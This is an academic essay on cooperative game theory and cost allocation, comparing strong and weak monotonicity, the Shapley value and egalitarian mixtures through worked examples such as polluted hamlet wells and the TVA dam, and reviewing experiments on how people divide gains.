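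Young's distinction helps least when costs change often and users can leave, as with a telephone network. If the company uses a core rule, some customers will at times pay more after a change that only made it cheaper to serve groups they belong to. If it uses the Shapley value, some group may at times have a reason to leave. The strength of that reason depends on how much the group overpays, which is 0.3% for navigation and power in the 515,000 game and 1.6% for H, K and L in Skåne. Savings this small might not cover the costs of negotiation and delay that come with leaving a joint project.

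## Should a charge also depend on other people's costs?

Suppose three hamlets in a water association each have a well that costs 10 a year to run, and serving any group costs the sum of its members' costs. Pollution then ruins the wells of hamlets 2 and 3, and supplying each of them now costs 100. Hamlet 1 still adds 10 to the cost of every group, so strong monotonicity keeps its charge at 10. The core also gives hamlet 1 a charge of 10, although it conflicts with strong monotonicity in other games. No hamlet's core charge can exceed the cost of supplying it alone, so the only core allocation is 10, 100 and 100.

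The solidarity objection is that members of an association may owe each other some help, and a rule cannot require that help if each member's charge depends only on their own marginal costs.

Equal division goes to the other extreme and charges each hamlet 70. A compromise is to mix the two rules, as Joosten proposed in 1996. An egalitarian Shapley value charges user i

xᵢ = a × (i's Shapley value) + (1 − a) × c(N)/n,

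where the weight a is a fixed number from 0 to 1. The table shows the charges after the pollution. Before it, all these rules charged each hamlet 10.

| Rule | Hamlet 1 | Hamlet 2 | Hamlet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (a = 1) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, a = 0.8 | 22 | 94 | 94 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, a = 0.5 | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Equal division (a = 0) | 70 | 70 | 70 |

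Casajus and Huettner (2014), in *Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games*, describe such a mixture as a flat tax on Shapley payoffs whose revenue everyone shares equally. With costs, the tax becomes a discount. At a = 0.8, each hamlet gets 20% off its Shapley charge. This leaves 42 of the 210 uncollected, so each hamlet also pays a levy of 14.

### Why the total might matter

Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, object that strong monotonicity ignores how much there is to divide. Under the axiom, a player's payoff cannot fall if the player's marginal contributions stay the same, even if the group goes from sharing a surplus of 100 to paying a cost of 100. Basteck and Huettner similarly point out that marginality makes a player's payoff independent of the wider economic environment, and they would be cautious about insisting on it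 when the total changes dramatically.

Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, argue on ethical grounds against giving nothing to players who contribute nothing. They cite John Rawls, for whom the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on what they produce, and Amartya Sen on distribution according to need. They say that applying the dummy condition to a whole society would justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

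This argument is about sharing gains and doesn't easily apply to costs. Someone who contributes nothing to a gain may well be in need, but someone who adds nothing to a cost may simply be thrifty or not use the service at all. Hamlet 1 is no better off than before, but its neighbours are worse off, so the case for charging it more has to rest on their need or on a promise of mutual help.

A promise is the more plausible basis. Before the pollution, no hamlet knew whose well would fail, so all three might have agreed to share part of any loss, as people do when they buy insurance. After the pollution, hamlet 1 would do better to leave than to pay 22. An egalitarian Shapley value therefore works only if members can't leave or are bound by an earlier agreement.

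### Weak monotonicity

Van den Brink and colleagues replace strong monotonicity with weak monotonicity, which also takes account of the total cost. In cost terms, a user's charge must not rise if neither the total cost nor any of the user's marginal costs rises.

If the wells go from polluted back to clean, the total cost falls from 210 to 30 and hamlet 1's marginal costs stay the same, so the condition still requires that its charge not rise. Hamlet 1 must therefore pay at least 10 after the pollution, but it may pay more. Strong monotonicity would require exactly 10.

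Weak monotonicity keeps some of the protection that Young wanted for managers. Basteck and Huettner note that it implies coalitional monotonicity, so if only one manager cuts costs, that manager never pays more as a result. It also implies constrained marginality, under which a user pays the same in two games if both the total cost and the user's marginal costs are the same. They prove that an efficient rule satisfies constrained marginality if and only if it is reallocation-proof, so weak monotonicity also keeps some protection against collusion.

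However, a division gains less by cutting costs. If one division of a three-division firm lowers the cost of every group it belongs to by 30, its charge falls by 30 under the Shapley value but by only 26 when a = 0.8. The other two divisions' charges fall by 2 each.

Mixing the Shapley value with equal division also weakens protection against other people's cost increases. When town A repaired its pipes and town B doubled in size, A's charge fell from 8 to 6 under the Shapley value but rose from 8 to 12 under equal division. A mixture that puts weight a on the Shapley value lowers the charge to 7.2 if a = 0.8 but raises it to 9 if a = 0.5. A pays more than before whenever a is below two thirds. Weak monotonicity allows this because the total cost rose.

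### Which rules are left?

Van den Brink and colleagues prove that the egalitarian Shapley values are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, anonymity, linearity and weak monotonicity. Anonymity means that renaming the users doesn't affect what anyone pays. Linearity is additivity plus the requirement that multiplying every cost by a number multiplies every charge by the same number.

Young's theorem does not require additivity. For games with at least three users, van den Brink and colleagues also avoid linearity by replacing it with a condition about costs that belong to one user. If such a cost rises, the other users' charges must all change by the same amount. With a = 0.8, for example, navigation would pay 5,200 of the 6,000 for the barges' bigger lock, and the other two purposes would pay 400 each.

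Casajus and Huettner showed that neither condition is needed. The egalitarian Shapley values are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity. Basteck and Huettner state this theorem for any number of users except two.

Van den Brink and colleagues offered a rule to show that their theorem needs linearity, but the rule is not weakly monotonic. It uses the Shapley value when the total cost is at most 10 and equal division when it is higher. Suppose three users have separate costs of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, so that the first pays 9. If the second user's cost rises by 1, the total rises to 11 and the first user's charge drops to 3.67, although the first user's marginal costs haven't changed.

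Additive games, such as the hamlets' wells, show why three users make a difference. By constrained marginality, a user's charge in such a game can depend only on that user's own cost and the total. Suppose hamlet 2's cost rises by 1 and hamlet 3's falls by 1. Hamlet 1's charge stays the same, so hamlet 2's charge must rise by as much as hamlet 3's falls. This holds whatever their initial costs, so for a given total, each extra unit of cost adds the same amount, the weight a, to a user's charge. Weak monotonicity prevents a from changing with the total, as it did in the rule with the threshold of 10.

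With only two users, there is no third user whose charge stays the same, so the weight a may vary. For example, a rule could charge the Shapley value but cap the difference between the two charges at 10. After A's repairs and B's growth, the towns' Shapley values are 6 and 18, so this rule would charge them 7 and 17. It is efficient, symmetric and weakly monotonic, but it isn't a mixture with a fixed weight.

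To extend the argument from additive games to other games, van den Brink and colleagues adapt the step in Young's proof that deletes terms. Deleting a term that doesn't involve user i would change the total cost, so they move its amount to another user's stand-alone cost. This leaves both the total and i's marginal costs unchanged.

Weak monotonicity also restricts a to the range from 0 to 1. Basteck and Huettner describe a rule that charges twice the Shapley value minus equal division. It satisfies coalitional monotonicity and constrained marginality, but after the pollution it would pay 50 to hamlet 1 and charge each of the others 130. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replace weak monotonicity with null player neutrality, under which adding costs that a user has no part in may affect that user's charge only through the total added. The only rules that satisfy this axiom together with efficiency,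 linearity and symmetry are mixtures with any weight, including negative ones.

The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994, is not weakly monotonic. It works like the Shapley value but replaces a user's marginal cost of joining a group with the average of the marginal costs of all the group's members. Under the formula in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies* (Béal and Navarro, 2020), hamlet 1 would pay 45 after the pollution and the others 82.5 each. Suppose instead that the only cost is 36. If it arises whenever hamlet 2 takes part, hamlet 1 pays 7 of it, and if it arises only when hamlets 2 and 3 both take part, hamlet 1 pays 8. Weak monotonicity requires the two charges to be equal, because the total cost and hamlet 1's marginal costs are the same in both cases.

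### A wider pattern

Each monotonicity condition names some figures and requires that a user's charge not rise if none of them rises. Naming more figures weakens a condition, because it then applies to fewer pairs of games, so more rules satisfy it. A condition that names the figures from several others leaves mixtures of the rules that those conditions would leave separately. *Deriving Egalitarian and Proportional Principles from Individual Monotonicity* (Funaki and Koriyama, 2025), a Waseda University discussion paper, credits Yokote and Funaki (2017) with a general method for such results. The cases in the table also assume efficiency and symmetry. "Net total" means the total cost minus the sum of all the stand-alone costs, so it falls when cooperation saves more.

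| Figures that must not rise | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The user's marginal costs | Shapley value |
| Total cost | Equal division |
| The user's stand-alone cost and the net total | Equal split of the savings |
| The user's marginal costs and the total cost | Mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division |
| The user's marginal costs, the total cost and the net total | Mixtures of all three rules |

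The last row restates a result by Yokote and Funaki, in *Weak Surplus Mononicity characterizes convex combination of egalitarian Shapley value*. The result requires at least four users. With three, a rule can charge each user their stand-alone cost plus an equal share of the term for all three. If a pair's term is a surcharge, its two members split it equally, and if it is a discount, all three users split it equally. This rule satisfies the condition in the last row, but it isn't a mixture with fixed weights, because it is the Shapley value when every pair's term is a surcharge and the equal split of savings when every pair's term is a discount.

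Funaki and Koriyama derive the equal split of savings from a weaker condition, without assuming linearity. They compare only games with the same net total, and require that a user pay no more in one game than in another if its stand-alone cost is no higher there. The TVA dam illustrates their proof. If navigation's stand-alone cost falls from 163,520 to zero and the total falls by the same amount, the net total stays at −141,858. The other purposes' charges therefore do not change, and by efficiency navigation's charge falls by 163,520. Doing the same for flood control and power brings all three stand-alone costs to zero, so the purposes share the −141,858 equally, at −47,286 each. Restoring navigation's stand-alone cost gives it a charge of 163,520 − 47,286 = 116,234.

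If the two games must instead have the same ratio of total cost to the sum of stand-alone costs, a similar proof leaves proportional division as the only possible rule. Each purpose then pays 74.4% of its stand-alone cost, so navigation pays 121,682, flood control 104,795 and power 186,107. Whether people should share savings equally or proportionally therefore depends on which quantity the monotonicity condition holds fixed.

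Their theorem also allows figures other than the stand-alone cost, as long as people accept the figure as each user's legitimate share. But a suitable choice of share leads to any rule that is linear, symmetric and efficient, including the Shapley value. With three users, the share that leads to the Shapley value is half the combined cost of the single user and the two pairs that include that user. For navigation this is (163,520 + 301,607 + 378,821)/2 = 421,974. The three purposes' shares exceed the actual total by 912,435, and taking a third of the excess off each leaves navigation paying 117,829, its Shapley charge. Monotonicity in the legitimate share therefore can't be used to choose between the Shapley value and its rivals until people agree on what that share is.

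Funaki and Koriyama also drop symmetry, and suggest that the resulting rules could protect minorities, support disabled people or take account of seniority. One type divides the savings in fixed unequal proportions. But the hamlets' wells involve no savings, so such a rule would still charge them 10, 100 and 100. The equal split of savings and proportional division would do the same. So basing charges partly on the net total doesn't help neighbours whose separate costs have soared.

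### The defence of strong monotonicity

Every egalitarian Shapley value except the Shapley value itself charges dummy users whenever the total cost is positive. If pleasure boating joins the TVA scheme and adds no cost to any group, the boaters pay 20,629 when a = 0.8, and each of the other purposes pays 6,876 less than before. The existing users therefore have a reason to list more dummy users. A dummy that can refuse to take part will do so, because it can meet its needs alone at no cost.

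Basteck and Huettner point out that adding the dummy condition to efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity leaves only the Shapley value. With three or more users, someone who accepts the last three conditions can therefore reject strong monotonicity only by accepting that users who add no cost should sometimes pay. A supporter of strong monotonicity needs to argue only that these users should not be charged, not that other people's costs are irrelevant in general.

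Mixtures also lower the charges of users with high costs, whether or not they need the help. Under the Shapley value, a landing at Birmingham cost 4.86 pounds for the smallest aircraft and 162.24 for a Boeing 707. A mixture with a = 0.8 would change these charges to 5.62 and 131.53 pounds. It is hard to see why solidarity should require a Fokker Friendship to subsidize a jet that needs a longer runway. The case for solidarity is stronger for the polluted hamlets, which did nothing to raise their costs, but a cost game doesn't include the reason a cost is high.

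Weak monotonicity leaves open the choice of the weight a. Van den Brink and colleagues show that all egalitarian Shapley values satisfy the same kind of consistency, so they differ only in how they treat two users. Each user pays the fraction a of their stand-alone cost, and the two split the rest equally. If hamlets 1 and 2 were alone, with costs of 10 and 100, they would pay 19 and 91 when a = 0.8. Agreeing on that division would also fix the weight for larger groups, but the axioms don't determine which division to choose.

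Van den Brink and colleagues also describe a bidding game that leads to these rules, in which charges become more equal as the risk of negotiations breaking down increases. This explains how bargaining might produce a weight, but a high risk of breakdown doesn't make equal charges fairer. Experiments on how people divide money could also suggest a weight, though it might not suit a different group or kind of cost.

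Strong monotonicity does not rule out help outside the cost-allocation rule. The association could divide the costs by the Shapley value and then vote on a separate levy. Taking 12 from hamlet 1 and giving 6 to each of its neighbours would produce the same payments as the mixture with a = 0.8. A separate levy lets members see how much help they are giving and base it on need instead of cost. But if the hamlets vote only after the pollution, hamlet 1 has a strong incentive to vote against the levy, whereas a mixture adopted beforehand would already commit it to pay.

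## Do people and institutions accept the axiom?

Young's test of a fairness principle is whether parties with different interests would voluntarily agree to apply it. The experiments on strong monotonicity concern gains, so the axiom applies in its original form, which requires that a person's share not fall if none of their marginal contributions falls. Most people in these experiments don't divide money this way. They give something to people who add nothing, and they take account of how much there is to share.

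### Impartial judges

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people at a Brown University laboratory to divide money among three others. In each of seven games, the judges saw how much every pair and the full group could earn, and nobody could earn anything alone.

The experiment had three versions. In the quiz version, recipients won virtual objects by answering questions. The objects had value only in combination, such as a left shoe with a right shoe. In the random version, recipients got the same objects without a quiz. The third version described three musicians who could play as a duo or a trio, with amounts ten times as large and no real recipients. The researchers dropped 12 judges who divided the money unequally when all three recipients were interchangeable, leaving 274.

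In one game, recipients 1 and 2 could earn $60 together and recipient 3 added nothing to any group. An efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule would give recipient 3 nothing, but only 27% to 35% of judges did so, depending on the version. The average gift to recipient 3 was $11.34 in the quiz version, $13.00 in the random version and $95.44 out of $600 in the musicians version.

De Clippel and Rozen tested coalitional monotonicity, but three of their games also allow a direct test of strong monotonicity. The table shows the average amount that judges gave to recipient 1, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

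| | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient 1 with either other recipient earns | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recipients 2 and 3 earn | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| All three earn | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Recipient 1 adds to the other two | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Recipient 1's Shapley value | 26.67 | 23.33 | 20 |
| Average given, quiz version | 17.70 | 19.07 | 20 |
| Average given, random version | 18.33 | 19.64 | 20 |
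| Average given, musicians version | 21.69 | 22.23 | 20 |

From left to right, one of recipient 1's marginal contributions falls and the others stay the same, so under strong monotonicity recipient 1's share cannot rise. In the quiz and random versions, the share rises at each step. The rise from the first game to the third is about three standard errors in the quiz version and about two in the random version. The judges seem to have responded to the larger total. The Shapley value gives recipient 1 less in the third game than in the first, but the judges did so only in the musicians version.

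An earlier version of the paper, De Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2013), in effect tests marginality. It estimates how each recipient's share in the quiz version depended on what each group could earn. What a recipient adds to the other two is the total minus what those two can earn alone, so under marginality, raising both amounts by a dollar should leave the share unchanged. Instead, a recipient gained about 33 cents for each extra dollar of the total but lost only about 12 cents for each extra dollar that the other two could earn. Under the Shapley value both figures would be 33 cents, and under equal division the second would be zero. De Clippel and Rozen used this comparison to reject the dummy condition, but in their linear model it rejects marginality just as firmly.

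The judges respected symmetry on average and, with a few exceptions, additivity. For games of this kind, the only rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity are mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division, and such mixtures fit the average choices closely. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz and random versions and 0.61 for the musicians. Weak monotonicity, which also takes account of the total, therefore describes the average judge better than strong monotonicity.

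The weight was the same whether or not the recipients had earned their objects, which is surprising if people see the Shapley value as a reward for effort. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that judges who didn't know how hard the quiz was may have treated its results as luck. The averages also combine quite different opinions. In the quiz version, 28 of the 84 judges divided the money exactly equally whenever the total was divisible by three, and the average weight among the others was 0.52.

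The quiz judges' choices fit coalitional monotonicity better. When only the total rose, 94% of them gave no recipient less. When recipients 2 and 3 could also earn more as a pair, 86% gave neither of them less. But equal division passes both tests, because the total rose each time.

### Games in which people can earn alone

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, ran two similar experiments, with 75 and 74 online workers, in which players could also earn something by themselves. The workers divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game. They gave interchangeable players equal shares in 87% of cases, but gave a dummy nothing in only 11%.

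The workers also violated additivity. Some games differed only in that each player could earn 5 more pieces alone. This change is the same for all three players and leaves the total unchanged, so an additive and symmetric rule would not change anyone's share. The workers kept the same division in only 58% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who always divided equally. D'Eon and Larson conclude that the workers could not have been following strong monotonicity, since their divisions would then have satisfied the dummy condition and additivity too.

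The workers gave much more weight to what players could earn alone than the Shapley formula does. In one game, A and B could each earn 10 alone and C nothing, but C added more than B to any group that included A. B and C had the same Shapley value, 15, and A had 30. The workers who divided unequally mostly chose a division between equal shares and 30 each for A and B with nothing for C.

The workers again mostly respected coalitional monotonicity. When only B's solo earnings rose, 97% gave B at least as much as before. When only the earnings of A and C as a pair rose, 77% gave neither A nor C less than before. All the totals were 60, so equal division passes these tests too.

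One worker explained that online players usually share loot equally whatever each has contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest that people might calculate more carefully when dividing costs or losses, which leaves an important gap in the evidence for cost allocation. Sharing a gain with someone who added nothing to it is generous, but charging someone who added nothing to a cost takes their money. I therefore expect fewer people to charge the pleasure boaters for the TVA dam than to share a fee with a musician who adds nothing to it.

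### People who bargain for themselves

Bargaining experiments are closer to Young's test than studies of impartial judges, because bargainers have interests at stake. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let groups of three chat for five minutes about how to divide a gain. Each group had one strong player, without whom the others could earn nothing, and the other two were interchangeable. The strong player's share rose with what that player could earn with just one partner, the direction strong monotonicity requires. But strong players got high payoffs only by leaving one of the others out.

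In another treatment, players who added nothing to any group still received an average of a fifth of the total. So people with money at stake also violated the dummy condition, even with no judge to impose generosity on them. Lu and Stancsics found that a mix of equal division and the nucleolus described their results better than the Shapley value.

A more structured procedure produced results closer to the Shapley value. In *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2021) recruited 264 students in Osaka to bargain in groups of four. Each player in turn announced how much they wanted, and a group formed once it could earn enough to meet its members' demands. In theory, this procedure gives players their Shapley values on average. But all four players reached agreement in little more than half of the cases at best, so the researchers scaled the payoffs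 up to sum to the full total before testing the axioms.

The experimenters tested strong monotonicity directly by comparing one player's payoffs in two pairs of games. In each pair, the player's contributions were at least as high in the first game as in the second. The player's average payoff was also at least as high in the first game, in all three versions of the procedure. The test is easy to pass because both games in a pair had the same total to divide, so equal division would have passed too.

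In a more demanding comparison from the same data, the same player adds exactly as much to every group in the third game as in the first, although the total is 200 instead of 100. Marginality requires the same payoff in both games, while equal division would double it from 25 to 50. The tests of additivity include this comparison, and nearly all of them were consistent with the axiom. But the players had agreed only to take part in a procedure whose theoretical outcome is the Shapley value, and nobody asked them to choose that value as a rule.

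The procedure also affects whether people cooperate. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *An experiment on the Nash program*, compared this demand procedure with one in which a player proposes a complete division and the others vote on it. The proposal procedure led to full cooperation more often, but when everyone cooperated, the demand procedure led to payoffs closer to the Shapley value.

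### Measuring how far a wage scheme departs from the axioms

Strong monotonicity compares two games, but researchers can usually observe only one set of wages at a firm. In *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function*, Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2016) get around this by measuring the distance between actual wages and the Shapley value, then splitting it into violations of efficiency, equal treatment of identical workers, and marginality. Their method requires observing wages only once, but it also requires knowing what every smaller group of workers could produce.

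In Mulligan's example, a capitalist and two identical workers together produce $17. The capitalist takes $6, pays one worker $5 and the other $3, and wastes the remaining $3. The method first gives each worker their average wage of $4, then divides the wasted $3 equally, and counts any remaining distance as due to marginality.

| | Owner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Squared change from the row above |
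|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payments | 6 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Equal pay for identical workers | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Missing $3 shared out | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each number in the last column is the sum of the squared changes in the three payments. These numbers add up to 11, which is also the squared distance between the first and last rows (9 + 1 + 1). Marginality therefore accounts for 6/11 of the squared distance, efficiency for 3/11 and equal treatment for 2/11.

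The method works because, by Young's theorem, wages that are efficient and treat identical workers alike can differ from the Shapley value only if they violate marginality. In the first of the three games that de Clippel and Rozen's quiz judges divided, the method attributes more than 99% of the squared distance from the Shapley value to violations of marginality.

The labels can mislead, however. Suppose the firm pays by a fixed joining order, with the owner first, so that the payments are 0, 10 and 7. This rule satisfies marginality but treats identical workers differently. Yet the steps above attribute 121.5 of the squared distance of 126 to marginality and only 4.5 to equal treatment. The result therefore depends on the order of the steps. Aguiar and colleagues let the observer give priority to either marginality or equal treatment, and they suggest averaging the two results if neither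 deserves priority.

They also apply their method to piece-work, where a worker's pay depends only on their own output or hours. Such schemes generally violate all the axioms. The piece-work scheme closest to the Shapley value violates only efficiency, so it avoids unequal treatment but does not pay out exactly what the firm produces. In one of their examples of wage bargaining, violations of equal treatment and marginality grow as the firm's bargaining power increases.

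### Rules in use

Firms often divide overhead, but in the 1980s they rarely used game theory to do it. Young summarises a chapter that Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg wrote for his 1985 book. They cite a 1981 study in which 80% of the firms surveyed charged their divisions for some of the cost of management and service departments, and they conclude that the methods proposed by theorists had had little effect on accounting practice.

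One reason may be that the data are hard to verify. Accountants can be legally liable for the accuracy of financial statements, so they want figures that others can check. The Shapley value depends on what it would cost to serve groups that never form, and no invoice can confirm those costs. This is only part of the explanation, because accounting standards are looser for charges within a firm.

Public works have mostly used other rules, such as SCRB at the Bureau of Reclamation and division by population in Skåne. Norio Okada's chapter in the same book describes how Japan used SCRB to divide the cost of reservoirs such as the Sameura Dam, built between 1963 and 1970. SCRB needs only the total cost, each user's stand-alone cost and the cost of serving everyone except that user. For four purposes, SCRB needs 9 figures and the Shapley value needs 15. For the six Skåne units, SCRB needs 13 and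 the Shapley value needs 63. For three purposes, as at the TVA, both rules need the same 7 figures, so a shortage of data cannot explain the preference for SCRB there.

Utilities have political reasons to depart from both the core and the Shapley value. Nicolas Curien, who studied French telephone prices for Young's book, estimated that local calls subsidised long-distance calls and that businesses subsidised households. He thought that other political and social goals might outweigh the case for removing these subsidies. Regulators had not generally accepted Ramsey pricing, economists' favourite pricing rule, even after more than fifty years of writing about it. Ramsey pricing puts the largest mark-ups on services whose customers are least sensitive to price.

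Chessa and colleagues say that cost-sharing problems arise in places such as airports, transit systems and water networks, and that the Shapley value attracts more interest than any other game-theoretic rule. That interest is mostly academic. The Birmingham landing fees, for instance, show what the rule would charge, but not whether the airport adopted it.

Machine learning uses the Shapley value differently, to explain a model's predictions. The players are the model's input features, and they share the gap between the prediction for one case and a baseline, such as the average prediction. If a model puts one borrower's risk of default at 30% and the average is 10%, features such as income and age share the difference of 20 percentage points. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) presents Young's theorem as the game-theoretic counterpart of a uniqueness theorem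 for such explanations. *ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative to the standard method, SHAP, reviews another set of axioms that leads to the Shapley value, with the dummy condition and differential marginality in place of symmetry and strong monotonicity. Under differential marginality, the difference between two features' shares depends only on the difference between what they add. Strong monotonicity is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but its appeal here is not evidence that people would accept it when dividing a bill, because features have no interests and pay nothing.
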